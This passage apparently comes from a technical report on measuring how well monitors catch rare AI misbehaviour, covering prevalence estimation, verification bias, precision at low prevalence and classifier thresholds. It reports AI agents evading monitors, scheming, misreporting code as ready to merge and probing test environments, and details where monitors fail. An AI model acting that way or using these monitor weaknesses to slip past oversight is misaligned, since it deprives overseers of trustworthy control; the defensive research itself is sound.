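Raising f from 1.0% to 1.2% lowers the estimate from 0.22%, or about one transcript in 450, to zero. Changing the sensitivity has much less effect. With f fixed at 1.0%, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 60% raises the estimate only from 0.22% to 0.34%.

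If a corrected prevalence estimate is negative, researchers usually report it as zero, because a negative prevalence is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, does this with a classifier that identifies similar review comments. The classifier wrongly labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the classifier labeled fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. But 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 9%. The researchers allowed for this by recalculating the estimate 10,000 times with different plausible error rates.

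*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected estimate. It combines the sampling errors in r, f and s, but the error in s matters little when p is small. Suppose a developer measures the false-positive rate f as 1.0% on 10,000 transcripts that people have confirmed are harmless, and knows r and s exactly. The 95% confidence interval is then about 0.8% to 1.2% for f, and about 0 to 0.44% for prevalence. To estimate prevalence to within 1 in 100,000 with this monitor, the developer would need nearly half a billion confirmed harmless transcripts. If f were 1 in 100,000, about half a million would be enough.

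The correction works better for common faults such as overselling than for scheming. If developers apply it to very rare cases and use the flag rate on ordinary traffic as the false-positive rate, the two rates are equal and the estimate is always zero, whatever the true prevalence. They can instead have people read the flagged transcripts and count the real cases. If the monitor flags 12,000 of a million transcripts and reviewers find 18 real cases, a sensitivity of 90% implies 20 real cases in total, or 0.002% of transcripts.

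Another mistake is to use a false-positive rate, f, measured on other traffic. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the same judge's sensitivity minus false-positive rate (s − f) was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates to correct both models' scores, the corrected scores could rank the wrong model higher with high apparent confidence. The error grows as s − f shrinks, because the correction formula divides by that difference.

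A developer comparing two versions of a model could make the same mistake. Suppose the flag rate rises from 1.2% to 1.4% with a new release. If f is 1.0% for both versions, the prevalence has doubled from 0.22% to 0.45%. But if f has risen to 1.2% because the new version uses more alarming language, the prevalence is still about 0.22%. The developer can tell which is true only by measuring f again on the new version's transcripts.

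### Reading transcripts at every score

Developers can also estimate prevalence by having people read a sample of transcripts. A simple random sample is inefficient for rare cases, since 4,000 transcripts would probably contain none if the prevalence were 0.01%. Stratified sampling is more efficient. The developer divides the transcripts into bands by monitor score, has people read a random sample from each band, and scales up the number of real cases found in each.

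Suppose that the monitor has scored a million transcripts and flags those that score 50 or more. Reviewers have time for 4,000 and divide them equally among four bands:

| Monitor score | Transcripts | Read | Real cases found | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 50–89 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 36 |
| 10–49 | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 90 |
| 0–9 | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
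| Total | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 45 | 166 |

In the second band, for example, each transcript that was read represents nine, so 4 real cases count as 36. The estimated prevalence is 166 in a million, or about 0.017%. At that rate, a simple random sample of 4,000 transcripts would contain less than one real case on average.

The total is still very uncertain, mostly because of the lower bands. The estimate of 90 is based on a single transcript, and the true number in that band could be from about 2 to 500. In the lowest band, the rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three, which would mean 2,700 real cases. Mislabeling one harmless transcript there as a real case would add 900 to the estimate, so reviewers should check any apparent case in a low band with particular care.

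For a given number of reviewed transcripts, the estimated total is most precise when each band's sample is proportional to the number of transcripts in the band times the standard deviation of their labels, rather than equal across bands. For rare cases, that standard deviation is close to the square root of the rate of real cases. If the lowest band contains one real case in 100,000, the best split is about 120 transcripts from the top band, 350 from the second and 1,760 from each of the lower two. The reviewers don't know these rates in advance, so they can begin with a small sample from every band and use the results to plan the rest. Lee and colleagues propose a similar approach for measuring a judge's error rates, with a pilot of about 10 examples of each type.

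A safety team will often prefer to read the whole top-scoring band, because it also wants to find and stop the real cases. It helps to set aside separate reviewing time for finding cases and for estimating how rare they are. Otherwise the urgent flags tend to take up all the time, and nobody reads the low-scoring transcripts that the estimate depends on.

### What happens when people check only the flags

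If the reviewers in this example read only the 10,000 flagged transcripts, they would find about 76 real cases and might report a prevalence of 0.008%, less than half the stratified estimate. They would also find no missed cases, so the monitor's sensitivity would appear to be 100% rather than the stratified estimate of 46%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to have the definitive examination than patients who test negative. People whose disease the test missed are then less likely to be counted, so the test looks more sensitive than it is.

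Transluce's verifier could introduce the same bias, because it reviewed only the cases the judge had called severe. It could remove false alarms but not restore severe cases the judge had missed, so it could only lower the reported rate. The judge found about 640 public sessions with monitor evasion that it did not consider severe. If a tenth of those were severe, the rate of severe cases would be 3.2% instead of 1.9%. The rubric also lowered the rate by telling the judge to treat unknown facts as reasons against severity. This was sensible for researchers who wanted to avoid false accusations, but taken alone, it makes the published figure more likely to be too low than too high.

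Some faults are also harder to detect than others. Transluce reports that its judges had more trouble with lies of omission, such as calling code ready to merge without mentioning that a required review never happened, because they had to check the whole transcript for something missing. A verifier that reads only flagged cases can't show how many of these lies the judges missed.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* included a check for missed cases. Two annotators read 30 whole sessions and rated how completely the automated search had captured the episodes in each. The average rating was 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. Thirty sessions are enough to reveal large gaps when roughly 40% of sessions contain an episode. But if one session in 100,000 were a real case, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 random sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

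Verification bias can also build up. If a developer uses confirmed flags to improve the next monitor, the new monitor learns to recognize the kinds of cases the old one already caught. Its measured sensitivity may rise with each version while it continues to miss the same kinds of harm. Reading a random sample of low-scoring transcripts can reveal these misses if they are fairly common. For rarer ones, the developer needs to create test transcripts with known harmful behavior, including kinds the monitor has never flagged.

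## Working out precision from published error rates

Real cases are rare in ordinary traffic, so researchers usually measure a monitor's sensitivity on labelled test transcripts that they select or create to include many real cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of monitors for AI agents. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share to see how the results would change. Estimating precision in ordinary use therefore requires a much lower prevalence in the precision formula than the tests had.

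### What the published tests measured

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that depart from their assigned task in ways that cause or risk harm. The best monitor, GPT-4.1-mini with a structured safety prompt, read each run one step at a time and flagged 95.4% of 108 rogue runs and 5.6% of 108 clean ones.

The paper also gives this monitor a precision of about 60% at a prevalence of 8.1%. The researchers projected that precision from the monitor's two error rates, and the prevalence is the share of rogue runs in a larger set that they assembled themselves. The projection is uncertain because six false alarms in 108 clean runs are compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 2.6% to 12%, which would put the precision between about 42% and 76%.

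*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models as monitors on 3,010 cases, half of them misbehavior. The cases covered safety and permission violations, answers biased by cues such as a user's opinion, and answers that gamed a task's scoring. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54).

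Yang and colleagues also further trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code. It then caught nearly all the insecure code in the test, with a false-positive rate of 3%. But it caught only 14% of coding answers that gamed the task, with a false-positive rate of 6%.

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) studied manipulation within a single reply. It defined ten kinds, such as covertly promoting a product or playing on a user's emotions, and had language models judge a balanced set of replies. The judge was told which kind to look for in one setup, and only to look for manipulation in general in another. The second setup is closer to the position of a developer who does not know what a model might do.

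*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors that look for scheming by reading what an agent did but not its chain of thought. The test had 7,500 runs, half of them scheming. The main results are given as partial AUROC, a summary score, which was 0.853 and 0.866 for the two best monitors. A reader can work out only a range for sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 20% from these scores.

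Abbasi and colleagues studied hijacked agents, which an outsider has redirected to serve the outsider's goal. The intent belongs to the attacker rather than the model, but the monitoring problem is similar. Besides their own detectors, they tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. They ran AlignmentCheck on two public test sets, AgentDrift and AgentDojo.

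### Precision at lower prevalence

Every row in this table comes from a constructed test. The precision figures apply each monitor's error rates to three lower prevalences.

| Monitor and target | Real cases in test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.01% | Precision at 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felicia and colleagues: GPT-4.1-mini, rogue coding agents | 50% | 95.4% | 5.6% | 15% | 0.17% | 0.0017% |
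| Yang and colleagues: trained Qwen3-4B, insecure code | 50% | 100% | 3% | 25% | 0.33% | 0.0033% |
| Yang and colleagues: same monitor, gaming of coding tasks | 50% | 14% | 6% | 2.3% | 0.023% | 0.00023% |
| Srivastav and colleagues: GPT-4.1, kind of manipulation known | 50% | 88% | 10% | 8.2% | 0.088% | 0.00088% |
| Srivastav and colleagues: o3, generic instruction | 50% | 48% | 3% | 14% | 0.16% | 0.0016% |
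| Storf and colleagues: best monitor, scheming agents | 50% | 87–100% | 20% | 4.2–4.8% | 0.043–0.050% | 0.0004–0.0005% |
| Abbasi and colleagues: logistic regression, AgentDrift | 50% | 77.1% | 19.2% | 3.9% | 0.040% | 0.00040% |
| Abbasi and colleagues: AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 50% | 87.4% | 31.3% | 2.7% | 0.028% | 0.00028% |
| Abbasi and colleagues: AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 85% | 88.3% | 3.8% | 19% | 0.23% | 0.0023% |

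At a prevalence of 0.01%, only about one flag in 300 is correct even in the best row. At one real case per million transcripts, about one flag in 30,000 is correct in that row. The rows can't be used to rank the monitors, because the tests had different targets and different harmless material.

When real cases are much rarer than false alarms, precision is close to the prevalence times the likelihood ratio, so it falls tenfold each time the prevalence does. It reaches 50% when the prevalence is

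p = f / (s + f)

where s is sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. For the GPT-4.1-mini monitor, this is 0.056 / (0.954 + 0.056), or 5.5%. Its flags would be mostly right in traffic where more than about one run in 18 went rogue and mostly wrong below that.

Srivastav and colleagues plot this decline for each kind of manipulation. When GPT-4.1 was told what to look for, its error rates, averaged over all ten kinds, give a precision of 90% if half the replies are manipulative, 49% at one in ten, 8% at one in 100 and 0.9% at one in 1,000. For excessive caution, which the researchers count as a way of steering users, GPT-4.1 had 82% precision and 99% sensitivity in the balanced test. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 22%, so at a prevalence of 5% about 19% of its flags would be correct.

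*PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports precision at one prevalence, 8%. In this benchmark, monitors see only the early steps of a plan and must predict whether it will end in an unethical act. The researchers took the 8% from estimates of the share of user requests that are malicious, which they acknowledge is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave.

A reader can convert a published precision to another prevalence without knowing the error rates behind it, because the likelihood ratio stays the same:

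new precision odds = old precision odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

In *PreAct-Bench*, Google's model Gemma3-27B had a precision of 34.9% at 8% prevalence, which means the odds that a flag was correct were 0.54. Moving to 1% prevalence multiplies those odds by 0.116, which gives 0.062, or a precision of about 6%. At 0.01% prevalence, precision would be about 0.06%.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (August 2025), its safety report on that model, provides a contrasting case in which the target is common. It describes a monitor that read chains of thought for deception, meaning that an answer misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. On conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic, the monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning answers and 4.8% of those from the earlier model o3. These flags include both correct detections and false alarms, so the monitor's false-positive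 rate on the GPT-5 answers can't have been much above 2%. Anthropic's internal flag rates, between 0.3% and 1.2%, set a similar ceiling.

If 2% of answers are deceptive, 79% of the flags from a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate will be correct. With the same error rates and a behavior that occurs in 0.01% of answers, only 1.8% would be correct. High precision on everyday deception is therefore no evidence that a monitor would be precise about scheming.

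### Hijacked agents and lookalikes

Abbasi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a detector that uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model. It combines counts of the tools an agent called with ten other features of the session, such as its length. The researchers set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new sessions, it caught 77.1% of attacks and had an AUROC of 0.879, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

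At a prevalence of 2%, 1,000 sessions contain 20 hijacked agents. The detector would raise about 203 alerts, of which 15 would be correct and 188 false. That is 12.2 false alerts for every true one, or a precision of 7.6%. A small neural network that used the order of the tool calls did better, with an AUROC of 0.936. It would raise about 58 alerts per 1,000 sessions with a precision of 23.8%, but it detected only 68.2% of the attacks.

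These results depend heavily on which harmless sessions are in the test. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless lookalikes. Abbasi and colleagues calculated its precision at the same 2% prevalence for three mixtures:

| Harmless runs in the test | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary, 27% lookalikes | 19.2% | 7.6% |
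| Lookalikes only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Precision varies threefold across the three rows, even though the monitor, threshold and prevalence are the same. A published precision is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say what the harmless material was.

In the middle row, lookalikes are 27% of the harmless runs but produce 55% of the false alarms. If they were 1% of harmless traffic, they would produce about 3% of this detector's false alarms, because the detector also flags so many ordinary runs.

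Lookalikes lower precision much more when a monitor rarely flags ordinary traffic. If a monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.01% on ordinary runs but flags 38.7% of lookalikes, and lookalikes are 1% of harmless traffic, its overall false-positive rate is about 0.4%, and nearly all the false alarms come from lookalikes. At a prevalence of 0.01%, precision would be about 44% without any lookalikes and 1.9% with them. Reducing false positives on ordinary transcripts further would then barely improve precision. A census of alarming statements would provide, among other numbers, the share of lookalikes in real traffic.

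The logistic regression also flagged 21.8% of sessions in which someone had tried to hijack the agent and failed. Abbasi and colleagues left these sessions out of the precision figures and scored them separately.

### What AUROC, F1 and g-mean squared hide

Most evaluations combine a monitor's two kinds of error into a single score, which makes monitors easy to compare but can hide how they would perform on rare cases.

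AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. The area equals the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless transcript. The accuracy index in the National Research Council's polygraph report is the same measure.

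AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen harmless transcript, so it does not depend on prevalence. It also gives equal weight to every part of the false-positive range. When real cases are rare, only thresholds with a very low false-positive rate are useful. The range from 0 to 0.1% is a thousandth of the whole, so a monitor can do badly there and still have an excellent AUROC.

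Two monitors with nearly the same AUROC can differ widely in precision. On AgentDojo, the AlignmentCheck prompt had an AUROC of 0.930 with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. With the prompt's own rule for raising a flag, the Llama version caught 90.0% of the attacks and the Claude version caught 88.3%. But the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless runs and the Claude version only 3.8%, so at 2% prevalence their precision would be 9.6% and 32%, respectively.

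Storf and colleagues reduce the problem by using partial AUROC, which covers only false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. They rescale it so that a perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.1, which makes the score equal to the monitor's average sensitivity over that range. Their best monitor scores 0.866. Since sensitivity can't fall as the threshold loosens, that monitor must catch at least 86.6% of real cases at a false-positive rate of 20%. The range in the table above comes from this minimum.

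Even this score is weak evidence of how a monitor performs at the lowest false-positive rates. A monitor that caught nothing until its false-positive rate reached 2.7%, and everything after that, would also have a partial AUROC of about 0.866, because it would have perfect sensitivity over 17.3 of the 20 percentage points. Real curves rarely look like this, but the score alone doesn't rule it out. A developer who needs a false-positive rate of 0.01% would have to see the curve, and would need far more harmless runs to draw that part of it accurately.

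F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 depends on how common real cases are in the test set, because it is calculated partly from precision. The GPT-4.1-mini monitor that Felicia and colleagues tested had an F1 of 0.95 with equal numbers of rogue and clean runs. If only 0.01% of runs were rogue and the error rates stayed the same, its F1 would be about 0.003.

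Indiscriminate flagging can also produce a relatively high F1. On a balanced test, a program that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a sensitivity of 100%, for an F1 of 0.667. The smallest model in *PreAct-Bench*, Qwen3-0.6B, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, ahead of GPT-4o at 0.613 and gpt-oss-120B at 0.455. But gpt-oss-120B had a projected precision of 89.6% at 8% prevalence, while a program that flags everything would have 8%. The low F1 of gpt-oss-120B came from missing 62% of the unethical plans, which is also a serious fault.

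For the same reason, an instruction that raises F1 can lower precision when harmful cases are rare. Srivastav and colleagues replaced o3's generic instruction with definitions of all ten kinds of manipulation, and its F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.71. Sensitivity rose from 48% to 67%, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 3% to 13%. The likelihood ratio therefore fell from 16 to about 5, and precision at 0.01% prevalence would fall from 0.16% to 0.05%. GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. Despite the lower precision, the longer instruction may still be worth using if missed cases would be very harmful.

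G-mean squared is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. Unlike F1, it doesn't reward a program that flags everything, whose specificity is zero. But it treats the two kinds of error as interchangeable, and for rare cases they are not. These three invented monitors have the same score:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | G-mean squared | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.34% | 0.90 | 0.10% |
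| 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.19% |
| 90.34% | 99.9% | 0.90 | 8.3% |

The last monitor misses nearly a tenth of the real cases, but its flags are about 80 times as likely to be correct as the first monitor's.

Sensitivity can mislead too, because a monitor may flag a bad transcript for the wrong reason. Felicia and colleagues tested a set of 847 text patterns that flagged 86.1% of rogue runs, but the first flag came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong. The patterns were matching harmless code, which is also why they flagged 77.8% of clean runs. Even the GPT-4.1-mini monitor first flagged too early in about 7% of the rogue runs it caught. Runs flagged too early still count as successes when whole transcripts are scored, but a reviewer who looked only at the flagged step would find nothing wrong and might close the case.

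### The false-positive rate a monitor needs

Instead of asking what precision a monitor would have, a developer can choose a precision and work out the false-positive rate it requires. Let P be the chosen precision. Multiplying both sides of the precision formula by its denominator and collecting the terms in f gives

P(1 − p)f = ps(1 − P)

f = (p / (1 − p)) × s × ((1 − P) / P)

For P = 50%, the last factor is 1, so false alarms must be exactly as numerous as correct flags. With a sensitivity of 90%, the highest acceptable false-positive rates are:

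| Precision wanted | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.01% | Prevalence 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2% | 0.081% | 0.00081% |
| 50% | 0.91% | 0.0090% | 0.000090% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 0.0010% | 0.000010% |

A developer who can accept nine false alarms for each correct flag can allow a false positive rate nine times as high as one who wants half the flags to be correct.

For half of its flags to be correct at a prevalence of 0.01%, the GPT-4.1-mini monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%, nearly 600 times lower than the 5.6% that Felicia and colleagues measured. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate would take about 31,000 harmless transcripts with no false alarms. At a prevalence of one in a million, demonstrating the required rate would take over three million.

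None of these tests is large enough to guarantee high precision when harmful transcripts are rare. Felicia and colleagues measured false alarms on 108 clean runs, Abbasi and colleagues on 825 harmless runs from AgentDrift, Yang and colleagues on 1,505 harmless cases, and Storf and colleagues on 3,750. A perfect monitor that raised no flags on 108 clean runs would have shown only that its false-positive rate was below about 2.7%. If 0.01% of transcripts were harmful, that limit would guarantee a precision of at least about 0.4%.

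In *PreAct-Bench*, GPT-5.4 had a projected precision of 100%, which means that it raised no false alarms in the test. The formula then gives 100% at any prevalence, because f is zero. A detector that read the full text of AgentDrift sessions also flagged none of the 825 harmless runs. Abbasi and colleagues put the upper limit of its false-positive rate at 0.4%, so at a prevalence of 0.01% its precision could be as low as about 2%.

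Very low false alarm rates occur in real use when the target is narrow. Anthropic's search for biological weapons misuse had roughly one false alarm per two million exchanges. At that rate, if a monitor caught 90% of real cases, about 64% of its flags would be correct even if only one exchange in a million were a real case. But a monitor for harmful intent in a model has no comparable list of dangerous subjects to search for.

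### From a test to real traffic

Applying test results at a lower prevalence assumes that sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same in deployment. Abbasi and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this.

Detectors can learn how a test set was made rather than how a hijacked agent behaves. The detector that flagged no harmless AgentDrift runs gave strong weight to the text "2026", which appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training runs and fewer than 5% of the attacked ones because the categories came from different templates. Real traffic would not contain this clue. When the researchers ran the detectors trained on AgentDrift on AgentDojo, every one had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. The logistic regression flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones there, a likelihood ratio of about 1, so a flag provided almost no evidence that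 a run had been hijacked.

Unfamiliar tools caused a more gradual failure. Abbasi and colleagues masked a growing share of the tool names in AgentDrift so that the detectors no longer recognized them. With no familiar tools left, the logistic regression's false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7% at the same threshold, and the neural network's from 4.5% to 73.7%. Randomly masking tool names during training mostly prevented this in the neural network, whose rate stayed between about 5% and 7%. Companies regularly give agents new tools, so a monitor that depends on particular tool names could become much less precise without anyone changing it.

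AlignmentCheck, which needs no training on either test set, worked better on AgentDojo than any of the detectors trained on AgentDrift. But the Claude version's false-positive rate was 3.8% on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. A developer who knew only the AgentDojo rate would expect a precision of 32% at 2% prevalence and might get 5%. Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the results there may overstate how well it works.

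Some of the difference between a test and deployment comes from apparently minor rules, such as how a monitor's unusable answers are scored. AlignmentCheck counts an unreadable answer as a flag, so it flagged the AgentDojo steps that Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to judge. Without those refusals, the false-positive rate on AgentDojo would have been 2.8% instead of 3.8%. Storf and colleagues gave a transcript 5 out of 10 when their monitor returned no usable answer, so a refusal that could trigger an alarm in AlignmentCheck might not trigger one in their system.

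Session length also matters. The runs that Felicia and colleagues assembled averaged 12.7 steps, far fewer than the real coding sessions in SWE-chat. If errors were independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 5.6% of 12.7-step runs would wrongly flag about 24% of 60-step runs.

The false-positive rate could also be lower in real use, because test designers often choose harmless material that is hard to judge. In *StepShield*, for example, the clean runs had the same task descriptions as the rogue runs, whereas much real traffic is routine work that no competent monitor would flag.

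Sensitivity measured in tests is more likely to be too high than too low. Srivastav and colleagues deliberately made the manipulation in their replies overt, and describe their results as a best case for detection. Storf and colleagues assigned harmful goals to the agents and, of the runs with such goals, excluded the roughly 49% in which the agent did not succeed. A model that schemed for reasons of its own might choose different actions and take more care to look innocent. However, the monitors in Storf and colleagues' tests never saw the chain of thought. Access to it could make a real case easier to catch if the model wrote down its plan there.

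Storf and colleagues found that choosing the best of 15 prompts worked about as well as more elaborate optimization. Most further tuning on artificial examples did not improve results in the more realistic environments, and some made them worse. Newer models are not clearly better either. With the generic instruction, GPT-5.4 had a lower false-positive rate than GPT-4.1 in the manipulation test (10% instead of 19%), but it missed more cases (27% instead of 20%).

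Developers can avoid the larger source of error by measuring the false-positive rate on their own harmless traffic and taking only the sensitivity from a test. If a monitor's false-positive rate on that traffic is 0.1% and its sensitivity in a test was 95%, its estimated precision at 0.01% prevalence is 8.7%. If it actually catches only half as many cases, its precision is 4.5%.

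## Setting the threshold and adding further stages of review

A monitor whose flags are right 8.7% of the time can be well worth running or nearly useless, depending on how serious a false alarm is and how much damage a missed case does. Developers can weigh these two harms to set the threshold, and can add further stages of review so that fewer false alarms reach people.

### When a flag is worth acting on

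Let q be the probability that a transcript is a real case, C the cost of acting on a harmless transcript, and L the loss from failing to act on a real one. If the developer acts, the expected cost is (1 − q)C, because the effort is wasted only when the transcript is harmless. If the developer does nothing, the expected loss is qL. Acting is better when

qL > (1 − q)C

Collecting the terms in q gives

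q > C / (C + L)

Suppose that reading a flagged transcript takes ten minutes and catching a real case saves 1,000 hours of repair work. L is then 6,000 times C, so a transcript is worth reading if its probability of being a real case is above 1 in 6,001, or about 0.017%. In the million-transcript example, flags have a precision of 0.09%, well above this threshold. Reviewers would spend about 1,700 hours on false alarms and save about 9,000 hours of repairs.

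L should include only the harm that acting would prevent, so it is smaller if reviewers fail to recognize some real cases or if the damage is already done. Nobody can put a reliable number on L for the worst outcomes, but the rule can also be used to work out what a decision implies about L. A developer who decides that 10,009 flags with nine real cases among them aren't worth reading is treating a missed case as less bad than about 1,100 wasted reviews. Colleagues can debate whether that is reasonable without agreeing on a value for L.

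The rule applies to each transcript separately, so precision averaged over a group of transcripts can be misleading. In the earlier example of stratified sampling, real cases made up 4% of the transcripts scoring 90 or more, 0.4% of those scoring 50 to 89, and an estimated 0.1% of those scoring 10 to 49. If missing a case is 700 times as bad as doing a review, the cutoff is 0.14%. The three bands together are above it, with 166 real cases in 100,000 transcripts (0.17%), but the lowest band is below it. Reading that band would take 90,000 reviews and find an estimated 90 real cases, which would justify only 63,000 reviews.

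### Working to a weekly budget

Many safety teams have a fixed number of reviewers, who read the highest-scoring transcripts until they run out of time. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its researchers read about 50 transcripts a week from its monitoring of internal use. OpenAI's load seems similar, since its roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months come to about 46 a week.

A budget is easier to apply than the cost rule because the scores only have to rank transcripts correctly, not be accurate probabilities, and nobody has to estimate L. A budget also makes the workload predictable.

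The disadvantage is that the effective threshold depends on traffic instead of risk. If traffic doubles, the 50 places go to a smaller share of transcripts, and the team misses some that it would have read the week before. In a quiet week, reviewers may read transcripts that aren't worth the time. If a new model starts misbehaving often, some real cases may go unread because other real cases have filled the places.

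The cost rule can show whether the review budget is too small. Suppose the team only has time to read the 1,000 transcripts in the top band. Each of the next transcripts has a 0.4% chance of being a real case, so they are worth reading if missing a real case is worse than doing about 250 extra reviews. An extra reviewer who read 50 of them a week would come across a real case about once every five weeks. The developer can decide whether that justifies the reviewer's salary.

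Teams should also rank transcripts by probability times loss when the possible harms differ in severity. A 1% chance that an agent copied a model's weights to an outside server may deserve attention before a 20% chance that it exaggerated a test result. The drawback is that less serious violations may never reach a reader, as happened with the two mass deletions of cluster jobs at Anthropic.

### Blocking an action or reading about it later

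Blocking usually needs a stricter threshold than later review, meaning a higher probability of a real case. A wrong block interrupts someone's work before any person has checked the flag, while a wrong flag in a review queue takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. But blocking can also prevent harm that a later reader could only help to repair, which raises L. The threshold depends on both, as these invented costs in hours of work show:

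| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Loss prevented in a real case | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the session | 2 hours | 1,000 hours | 0.20% |
| Read the transcript later | 5 minutes | 500 hours | 0.017% |
| Refuse one action and let the agent retry | 1 minute | 1,000 hours | 0.0017% |

Ending the session requires a probability 12 times as high as reading the transcript later does. Refusing a single action requires the lowest probability of the three, because the agent can usually continue in another way.

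Claude Code's auto mode relies on low-stakes refusals of this kind. Anthropic built its classifier in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. It wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. The second stage reads the same text, reasons about it, and makes the final decision, which reduced wrong blocks to 0.4%.

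Sessions in SWE-chat average 59 tool calls. If errors are independent, the first stage alone would wrongly block at least one action in 99.5% of sessions of that length, and both stages together would do so in 21%. The real figures should be lower because auto mode allows many routine actions without running the classifier. After a wrong block, the agent usually only has to retry, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

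Anthropic chose a harsher response in August 2026 for its own tests of unreleased models. When a classifier detects that a model is aggressively probing the test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A fairly low threshold can make sense despite the harsh response, because a false alarm wastes one test run, while a missed escape could damage another organization's systems.

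Anthropic ran the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks on transcripts of the cybersecurity incidents. Every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. One flagged turn is enough to end a session, which would defeat the purpose of a cybersecurity test, so Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in such tests.

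### Combining two stages

A second stage that reads only what the first has flagged removes false alarms but also loses some real cases. Let s₁ and f₁ be the first stage's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Let s₂ and f₂ be the second stage's rates among the transcripts that the first stage flagged. Then

odds after both flags = odds before × (s₁ / f₁) × (s₂ / f₂)

In auto mode, the first stage missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real overeager actions, and the two stages together missed 17%. The first stage has a likelihood ratio of 93.4 / 8.5, or about 11. The second stage multiplies this by about 19, giving the full pipeline a ratio of 83 / 0.4, or about 208. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, precision would rise from 1.1% after the first stage to 17% after both. Because the set has only 52 real cases, the full pipeline's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

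The formula is exact when s₂ and f₂ are measured on transcripts that the first stage has already flagged. But developers often know only how each monitor performs on its own. Multiplying the standalone likelihood ratios is valid only if the monitors' errors are independent given the truth. This means that among harmless transcripts, a flag from one monitor doesn't change the chance of a flag from the other, and the same holds among transcripts with harmful intent.

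Two similar language models reading the same text are unlikely to meet this condition. The novelist's poisoning scene that alarms one will probably alarm the other. If both monitors have a false-positive rate of f and their flags on harmless transcripts have a correlation of ρ, the second monitor flags this share of the first one's false alarms:

f + ρ(1 − f)

The same expression with s in place of f gives the share of the first monitor's correct flags that the second one confirms. In the million-transcript example, adding a second monitor with the same 90% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate gives these results:

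| Correlation between the monitors | False flags left | Real cases left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8.1 | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 8.2 | 0.75% |
| 0.5 | 5,050 | 8.6 | 0.17% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the stages' errors leaves almost 11 times as many false flags as independence would. A developer who multiplied the stages' standalone likelihood ratios would expect a precision of 7.5% but get about 0.75%.

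There seems to be no published figure for the correlation between two language models used as monitors, but an Anthropic experiment allows a comparison between a model and people. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced an ordinary request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused the command 143 times, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

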